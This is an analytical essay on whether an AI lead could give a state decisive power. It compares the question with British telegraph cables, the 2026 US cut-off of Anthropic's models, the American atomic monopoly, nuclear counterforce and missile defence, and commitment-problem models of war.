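Countries that invent a military technology also fall behind in using it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy had the world's best battleships and at first wanted the carrier's planes mainly to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives this example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) and warns that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI.

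In Michael Horowitz's theory of "adoption capacity", the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how hard it is for a military to reorganise around it. Adoption is less expensive when the innovation uses commercial technology. Reorganising is harder when the innovation changes what members of a force see as its main job, or threatens the status of its leading members, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A leading military often finds it hardest to change, because its officers see little need to reorganise a force that is already the best.

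Horowitz expects AI to spread quickly between armed forces if they can adapt commercial systems, which would narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals. Leads would last longer if the most useful military systems came from secret defence research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. He was writing about AI designed for narrow tasks. The general-purpose models developed since then meet conditions for both outcomes, because companies sell them commercially but only a few can afford to train the best ones.

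In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a country can steal the plans and still be unable to build a copy that works as well. Before the First World War, Germany responded to Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* within a few years. A modern fighter is much harder to match. According to Gilli and Gilli, the F-35 has more than 300,000 parts and 5.6 million lines of software code, compared with about 1,000 lines in the American F-4 of 1958.

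A small change to one part of a complex weapon can cause problems in many others, and engineers learn to solve these problems through years of testing. Much of what they learn stays within their teams and is never written into the plans. Gilli and Gilli give the example of China's J-20 stealth fighter, which relied on Russian engines because China had trouble building a good enough one. Complexity delayed China's effort, but China has since fitted the J-20 with its own engines.

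The two theories together suggest that a lead in AI models will usually be shorter than a lead in the weapons that use them. A rival can distil a model by training its own on the model's answers, but it has no similar way to copy a jet engine or a lithography machine. This could change if AI systems learn to solve the engineering problems that now take experienced teams years, because followers would then need less of the unwritten knowledge that makes today's weapons hard to copy.

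### Whether an intelligence explosion would slow leaks

Kokotajlo first argued that a lead of a few years could survive while AI sped up progress ten- or a hundredfold. He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake by confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The follower will reach the leader's present position in three years. If progress speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

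The effect of faster progress on a lead depends on where the ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret and follows the same path, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, like a car that starts accelerating a few seconds before another. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, both sides speed up together and the lead in time shrinks. Faster progress therefore makes a lead more powerful only if the leader can make many more discoveries and keep them secret.

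A leader in AI might be able to keep its discoveries from rivals. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that still work at a human pace. An AI company might also need to protect knowledge held in one organisation for only a few months or years, whereas Britain had to protect knowledge spread across a whole economy for decades. He also doubts that the need for income would force the leader to sell its discoveries, since investors have funded AI companies through years of losses.

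Once AI systems did most of the research, perhaps only a few people would understand the latest methods, and a rival could no longer learn them by hiring an engineer or placing a spy in the research team. A company could also monitor its AI systems more closely than any employer can monitor thousands of workers.

However, keeping the knowledge in AI systems creates another weakness. A thief who copied the leading model's parameters could run the automated researchers on any suitable chips and use them to make further discoveries, whereas a spy such as Anthony Blunt could pass on only the documents he saw.

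In a comment on his review, Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear whether slower leaks would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink as progress speeds up. He still thought a decisive lead was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change.

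## Power over countries that depend on the leader's systems

A state can also gain power over other countries without fighting or outgrowing them, if they rely on a network or service it controls. It can read what they send, ration their access or cut them off. Britain had this power in the age of the telegraph, when British companies owned most of the world's undersea cables. The United States used a similar power over AI in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two strongest models.

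### Surveillance and denial

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". In their account, newcomers to a network usually connect to the points with the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later find they can use the hubs against other countries.

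A government with authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. Banks arrange foreign payments through the messaging system of SWIFT, a Belgian company, and the United States and its European allies could make SWIFT hand over records and expel Iranian banks. American agencies also collected vast amounts of foreign data from American internet companies, but Farrell and Newman found that the US government had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off.

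### Britain's telegraph cables

The first undersea telegraph line ran from Dover to Calais in 1850. A lasting Atlantic cable followed in 1866, and British lines reached India in 1870 and Australia in 1872. Several British companies merged in 1872 to form the Eastern Telegraph Company. By 1901 it had more than 100,000 nautical miles of cable, according to *Empire in Wire*, an article about its network. The company's routes avoided foreign territory where possible and ran through British colonies.

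Other countries found the network hard to copy. The cables needed gutta-percha, a natural latex from South-East Asian trees, and British Singapore was the centre of the trade. British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships in 1896. Britain also had islands in every ocean where it could put relay stations. In 1892 its companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cables.

Governments in Britain and its colonies paid for a telegraph cable across the Pacific that private companies had not wanted to build. In 1902 it connected Canada with Fiji, Australia and New Zealand. This completed the All-Red Line, a network named after the colour of British territory on maps, which could carry messages around the world without passing through a foreign country.

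Britain used this position within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, when a British ship cut Germany's five cables through the English Channel. Germany could still send messages by radio or over neutral countries' cables, but Britain could listen to the radio signals, and many of the neutral cables passed through British territory. In an essay comparing the cables with AI, Aashish Reddy writes that cutting them forced German traffic onto routes that Britain could monitor, censor or deny.

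Reading the traffic helped Britain bring the United States into the First World War in April 1917. That January, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, with help recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. His ministry sent the offer over an American diplomatic line that President Woodrow Wilson had let Germany use for peace talks. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers read the message. Britain then got another copy in Mexico City so that it could show the text to the Americans without admitting that it was reading their cables.

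Cutting Germany off had much less effect, since Germany fought on for four years. Britain had also planned to use its control of communications, shipping and finance to wreck the German economy. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that Britain gave up most of this plan within weeks because it did too much damage to British and American trade.

Germany tried to cut British cables too. In November 1914 a landing party from the cruiser Emden attacked the cable station on the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, the Germans cut a fake cable that the staff had made. The museum says spare routes and the Royal Navy's strength kept the All-Red Line working almost without interruption throughout the war.

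Britain's rivals had begun building their own cables well before 1914. Germany opened lines to New York through the Azores in 1900 and 1904, and the United States extended a cable to Hawaii in 1902 and to the Philippines in 1903. These lines made their owners less dependent on British cables in peacetime, but Germany could not protect its lines in war without control of the sea. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables during the war and turned one of them into a British line to Canada.

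Radio was a better answer because no ship could cut it, though anyone could listen. British companies still owned 42.7 percent of the world's cables in 1923, according to ZME Science, but shortwave radio and the Depression nearly bankrupted the cable companies in the 1930s. Britain's advantage lasted about half a century. Rival cables slowly reduced it before radio made cables less important.

### The central points in AI

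Closed AI models run on their developers' servers or on those of a cloud company, which rents out computing power. Every request from a foreign user therefore passes through a server where somebody can record or refuse it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. A 2018 American law lets the authorities demand data from American providers, including data stored abroad.

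Cloud companies can also cut customers off. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

Requests to an AI model can reveal more than telegrams did. A ministry that uses a foreign company's model to look for flaws in its software also gives that company a list of the flaws. Developers can trace how people use their models, as Anthropic did when it accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic has agreed to notify the American government of malicious activity involving its models. These notices would help the government catch hackers, but they would also show officials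 some of what foreign users are doing.

A hospital or ministry can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where the developer can neither see the requests nor switch the model off. This is the main difference from the telegraph, since users could not make their own copy of a telegraph line. The user still needs suitable chips, and American export controls can limit their supply.

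### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and at first decided itself which organisations could use it. It limited access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reports that organisations in more than 15 countries used it to check their systems, including some that ran hospitals, power grids and water supplies. The European Union was still trying to get access in June.

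By then Anthropic had two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

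Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. This suggests that Washington now has the tool Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet. However, The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* notes that controls on software raise constitutional questions.

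Two weeks later, more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them. Meanwhile, it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the normal way to release models.

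CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) describes officials choosing which organisations could use the newest models. The White House denied that it approves private companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme whose membership was unclear to people outside the administration.

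OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September with different levels of access. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

### How allies reacted

The June order affected America's allies as well as its rivals. The European Union said the order showed the need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister warned against relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this leverage.

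It is unclear whether Britain asked for an exemption. Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that the British government did ask and learned that it had "zero chance". But according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, the prime minister's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed giving access to "trusted partners", a term that could mean countries or companies.

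Australian security agencies also lost access, although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said Washington had been wrong to withhold Mythos from these partners and they should get priority, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

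Losing access to a cyber model can be worse than losing an ordinary service. If an ally's defenders cannot use Mythos, foreign agencies that can, such as the National Security Agency, may find weaknesses in the ally's networks before the defenders do.

However, the order is only partial evidence that an AI lead lets a state make others obey. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Washington proved that it could cut foreign governments off, but it does not seem to have demanded anything from them in return for lifting the order, so the order does not show whether they would change their policies to regain access.

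### The options of middle powers

Very few countries other than the two leaders can afford to build their own frontier models. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* calls a British budget of about £500 million over two years "grossly insufficient" without private money. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, according to Segal, who counts 40 notable American models that year, 15 Chinese and three European. Mistral, the leading French developer, was seeking money in June 2026 at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

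Middle powers could pay for far more through joint projects than any of them could alone. Britain and Canada, for example, have agreed to share computing power. The members of a joint project would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the results, and they would still need American chips.

Open-weight models are much cheaper. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that Chinese models have become the worldwide default for developers who want to run and modify a model themselves. It also warns that they are easier to misuse than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. These weaknesses, and a lag of several months behind the frontier, could be serious drawbacks for a government looking for flaws in its power grid.

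China gains less leverage from its open models than the United States gains from its closed ones, because China cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It could stop its companies from releasing new models, and users would then fall further behind each month. A country could therefore hedge by using American models for its most demanding work and keeping Chinese ones as a reserve.

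Several governments have moved closer to Washington since the ban. In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration aims to protect sensitive technology and reduce excessive dependence on outside suppliers, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories will also set up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption, but these do not guarantee access to American models.

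The Emirates have tied themselves especially closely to the United States. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes a joint AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts. The campus would give the Emirates computing power on their own soil and the United States a partner with reasons not to share technology with China.

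Countries can also make themselves useful to the leader. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before its release. The American government later asked developers not to give the institute new models before launch, but had dropped that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Netherlands has a stronger position, because American chips depend on ASML's machines. Withholding them would hurt the Netherlands too, since ASML needs its customers and American parts.

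### How substitutes limit the leader's leverage

A cut-off costs the customer the difference between the leader's model and the best substitute, plus the disruption of switching. Suppose switching takes s months, during which the customer loses the model's whole value, and the substitute is then worth a fraction q as much. In a ban of T months, where T is at least s, the customer loses this share of the model's value:

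(s + (T − s)(1 − q)) / T

The table uses two invented numbers: the substitute is worth 80 percent as much, and an unprepared customer needs two months to switch.

| Length of the ban | Unprepared customer's loss | Loss with a substitute ready |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 100% | 20% |
| 3 months | 73% | 20% |
| 1 year | 33% | 20% |
| 2 years | 27% | 20% |

Most of the damage from a short ban comes from surprise, and customers can prepare for the next one. The loss that preparation can't prevent grows with the capability gap. If the substitute were worth only 30 percent as much as the leader's system, even a prepared customer would lose 70 percent of the system's value. This supports the claim that a wider lead gives more power, but the lead should be measured against the best alternative supplier. Britain is much further behind the United States in AI than China is, yet as long as it can use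 Chinese open-weight models, an American ban would set it back only about as far as China lags behind the United States.

That could change in an intelligence explosion. Segal thinks middle powers might then never catch up, and the best open models could fall far behind too. Reddy calls countries in this position "model-taker" economies, whose productivity depends on continued access to foreign models.

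Using the leverage also gives customers a reason to leave. Farrell and Newman write that China reconsidered its whole reliance on foreign chips after the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American supply chains in 2018. They think the greater danger to American power would come from allies, who depend more heavily on American-led networks and are better able to build alternatives. The 2026 ban was probably too short to drive many customers away, but it gave allied governments a reason to pay for a second supplier, even an inferior one.

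## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

The United States, Russia and China are much harder to coerce than the peoples Britain conquered, because each could destroy a rival's cities even while losing a war. None of those peoples could do serious harm to Britain itself. The Zulus, for example, destroyed a British force at Isandlwana but could not attack Britain.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, protects these countries. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, technology and security specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained that when both sides can retaliate, the side that cares more about a dispute and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war usually wins, even if it is weaker. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, for example, but Washington has little influence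 over Moscow on matters Russia considers vital.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country leading in AI would need to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they are used (a counterforce attack) or have a defence that stops whatever missiles survive.

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. At first it had very few, according to declassified figures.

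| Year | American bombs | What the Soviet Union did |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Began a crash programme to build its own bomb |
| 1946 | 9 | Opposed the American plan for international control and started its first reactor |
| 1947 | 13 | Tightened its hold on Poland and Hungary |
| 1948 | 50 | Backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | Lifted the blockade in May and tested a bomb in August |

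The United States gained little in negotiations from its nuclear monopoly. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped the bomb would make his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, more flexible about Eastern Europe. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

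During the Berlin blockade, President Harry Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until an airlift defeated it. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred Soviet forces from shooting down the airlift's planes or invading Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have done either if the United States had had no bomb.

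Some people wanted the United States to act before its nuclear monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Several senior officers also argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise, according to Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

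Historians explain this restraint in several ways. David Alan Rosenberg stresses how weak the American atomic force was. In 1948 it had only about 30 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. According to estimates in a military study of May 1949, dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but the Soviet Union would go on fighting and could overrun Western Europe. The Soviet Union had just survived the Second World War, which killed about ten times as many of its people.

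Nina Tannenwald emphasises moral revulsion, which she thinks began to make nuclear weapons taboo soon after Hiroshima. American leaders also doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack, and many officials thought they had more time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. David Holloway argues that Stalin acted unimpressed because he thought any sign of fear would invite more pressure.

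The weakness of the American arsenal explains American restraint better in the first years than in the later ones. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could barely reach American cities. Marc Trachtenberg has shown that many American officials in this period were interested in preventive war, so their restraint was not inevitable. Pimpale quotes President Dwight Eisenhower's objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

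### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

An AI leader might gain more in smaller disputes than the United States did from its nuclear monopoly. Critics whose work Hatz reviews point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the bomb was a single type of weapon. A threat to destroy Moscow over Poland's borders was hard to believe, but an AI leader could threaten a cyberattack that would kill few people. AI could also speed up research on better AI, whereas owning bombs did not help physicists design new ones.

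The Soviet Union could not strike back at the American mainland in 1949, yet the United States still failed to make it give way on most matters. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, according to a Pentagon estimate, so an American AI lead would have to overcome a much stronger deterrent than the United States faced during its atomic monopoly.

The end of the atomic monopoly was also easier to detect than the end of an AI lead would be. On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test on a paper filter. Air sampling cannot detect a secret AI system, so a leading state might overestimate its lead, and a trailing state might panic about a gap that does not exist.

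### The case that AI could disarm a rival

Long before recent progress in AI, some scholars thought second-strike forces were becoming vulnerable. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press described how the United States might destroy Russia's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, reports that their plan used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. The plan assumed Russia would be on low alert, and Pimpale considers several of its other assumptions optimistic. Lieber and Press stood by their warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

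Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that accuracy had made a counterforce attack easier and less deadly to civilians. The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, so a missile that lands half as far from the silo needs only about an eighth of the power. Small warheads would produce little fallout. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) concludes from this work that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

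In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that find even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sneak into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. He gives no designs or costs for these systems, so his argument depends on the claim that superintelligent researchers would work out how to build them.

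Pimpale's case is more specific and does not require superintelligence. He argues that known technologies could make a disarming attack possible if they were cheap enough, and that AI could cut the cost of military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. He expects that a country with a large enough AI lead would take two to five years to build what it needs.

The financial figures Pimpale cites support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for 50 to 70 percent of spending, and production accounts for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by 70 to 80 percent. He thinks AI could make components much cheaper too, but materials, factory work and testing would still cost something.

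### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, but the ocean is noisy and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew heard the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to look for the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have limited endurance. The other side could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

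A single sighting is of little use unless the attacker can keep track of the target. A submarine that moves at speed v for a time t after the last sighting could be anywhere within an area of

π(vt)²

An hour after an attacker loses track of a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres. After six hours, the area is about 11,300 square kilometres. An attacker who loses track of several submarines would soon have to bombard very large areas of sea.

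The same problem applies to mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Chinese and Russian missiles. AI could be very useful for finding them because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study. But the defender can respond cheaply by building decoys, putting netting over roads, or moving the trucks at night and under cloud. A weaker country can do all of this without AI as good as the leader's.

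The attacker's best chance would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when China and Russia keep their mobile launchers at known bases and most of their missile submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. The defender could remove much of this advantage by keeping more of its forces on patrol, although that would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

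Past leads in detection also did not last. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, which later built quieter submarines.

Faster research could shorten such cycles. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The thought experiment is about scientific knowledge and does not forecast when any navy would have the sensors.

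### Disrupting command

An attacker might instead try to stop its rival from ordering retaliation. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive in ten minutes or less. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond.

AI-assisted hacking could add to the delay by disabling warning systems or interrupting orders. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that AI could also make leaders' information less reliable. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions would not solve this problem.

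A delay in retaliation helps the attacker only if the attacker can destroy the rival's weapons before the delay ends. Pimpale roughly estimates that killing a country's leaders would gain about ten minutes, while a successor confirmed their deaths and took command. Submarines could still retaliate long after that. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has a Cold War system, often called "Dead Hand", that passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if Moscow is hit.

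In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) add that much of this technology is old, simple and not connected to any network. They think AI might still be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. But the defender could respond by authorizing more officers to launch, or by building a system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. Either measure would make a disarming attack less likely to work and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

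### Missile defence

A defence that could stop a few dozen missiles would not protect the United States from a full Russian or Chinese attack, but it might stop the missiles that survived a successful American first strike. By Pimpale's figures, the American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys.

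Cost is a large part of the problem. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The tenfold price cut he predicts from AI would make the two weapons equally expensive, and the attacker could regain its advantage with cheap decoys. The defender would have a clear advantage if the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000.

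Interceptors in space could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys. But they circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are in the right place at any given time. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale thinks a superpower with much cheaper manufacturing could afford about 100,000.

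Rivals would see a missile defence system being deployed. They could respond by building more missiles, or weapons that avoid the defence, such as Russia's planned nuclear torpedo, Poseidon. Missile defence is therefore unlikely to protect an attacker on its own. It would be more useful after a first strike that had already destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

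The difficulty of destroying nearly everything becomes clear from a simple calculation. If a rival has N launchers and an attack destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is

p^N

The table gives the results for 200 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
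| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Missile defence would improve these odds. Suppose the attack destroys each launcher with 99 percent probability, each survivor fires one missile, and the defence stops 90 percent of those missiles. The chance that none gets through rises from 13 to 82 percent. A surviving submarine would be a much bigger problem than a surviving launcher, because one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

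Even an 82 percent chance of success might not be good enough. If q is the chance of retaliation, G is the value of success and L is the loss if retaliation comes, an attack is worthwhile only when

(1 − q)G > qL

With q at 18 percent, the loss has to be less than about four and a half times the gain. Few leaders would accept those odds if the loss included New York or Shanghai and the alternative was peace. A leader who believed the enemy was about to attack anyway might accept them.

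Real failures would not be independent. Suppose a new sensor has a 99 percent chance of finding all 200 launchers and a 1 percent chance of missing them all because the enemy has discovered how to fool it. Each launcher still has a 99 percent chance of being found, but the chance that none survives is 99 percent, compared with 13 percent if failures were independent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, all 200 survive. The attacker's confidence would depend almost entirely on how likely it thought the enemy was to have an unknown countermeasure.

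No government could fully test whether an AI lead would overcome nuclear deterrence. It could practise following submarines or attack a model of the enemy's computer network, but rehearsing the whole operation against the real forces would risk war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

Strategists disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would be useless because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI lead could make American threats more believable even if the United States could not fully protect itself.

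Rapid progress in AI could also favour the attacker. A rival might not notice that software had become much better at analysing existing images, though it would notice thousands of new satellites. If the improvement came suddenly, the rival might not take countermeasures in time. This is the most plausible way AI could threaten second-strike forces, though the attacker's armed forces would still need time to check the results and plan an attack.

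According to the forum post, the United States could "probably not" disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could improve its existing weapons while they still deter an attack. The current American lead of about seven months supports this view, since it is much shorter than the two to five years that Pimpale allows for construction. Russia has many more warheads but little AI of its own, so it might find it harder to keep up over several decades. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable.

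### What a leader could gain below the nuclear level

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than its influence abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans for a threat of nuclear war to be believable. Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI leader could win more wars in which nuclear powers support opposite sides or fight over third countries. They think that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

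The leader could also put pressure on a nuclear rival through trade, hacking and propaganda. Such pressure has a poor record when the stakes are high for the target. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success coercing it on matters it cares about. The leader would probably do better by making many small demands, none important enough to risk nuclear war over.

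Making demands of a nuclear-armed rival is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which one will provoke a nuclear threat. A government might accept years of economic decline and then threaten nuclear war over a minor incident that seemed to put its survival at risk. Taiwan would be an especially dangerous case, because Chinese leaders regard it as part of their country while many Americans see it as a distant partner. An AI lead could improve America's odds in a battle for the island, but it would not change which side cared more about the result.

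## How a rival reacts when it expects to fall behind

A state that sees its rival pulling ahead in AI could sabotage the rival's data centres, or even start a war, while its own forces are still a match for the rival's. The larger and faster-growing the lead it expects, the stronger its reason to act early. The prospect of a decisive advantage could therefore cause a conflict before either state has that advantage.

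### The commitment problem

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, even if both governments agree on who would probably win. War is destructive, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained that such a settlement can fail because nothing will make the rising state keep a promise not to exploit its strength later.

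An example shows how small the shift in power can be. Two states dispute a prize, such as a territory, that pays 1 in every period to whoever controls it. Both value a payment next period at 0.9 times the same payment today, so permanent control is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

A war permanently decides who gets the prize, which is worth 10, and reduces each side's payoff by 1. The weakening state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, so its expected payoff from fighting now is 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4.

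Suppose the rising state offers it the whole prize for this period in return for peace. From the next period on, the weakening state's chance of winning will be p. The rising state will then offer it only as much as a war would be worth, which is 10p − 1. Peace is therefore worth

1 + 0.9(10p − 1) = 0.1 + 9p

This is less than 4 if p is below about 43 percent. A drop of seven percentage points is enough to cause a war, even though the rising state offers everything it can in the meantime.

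The two states together get 8 from a war and 10 from peace, so both could gain by avoiding war. If the weakening state's chance of winning, p, were going to fall to 20 percent, a guaranteed third of the prize in every later period would make it willing to wait. The rising state would get 6, compared with 4 from fighting. But once it had become stronger, the rising state could stop giving up that share, because a war would then be worth only 1 to the weakening state.

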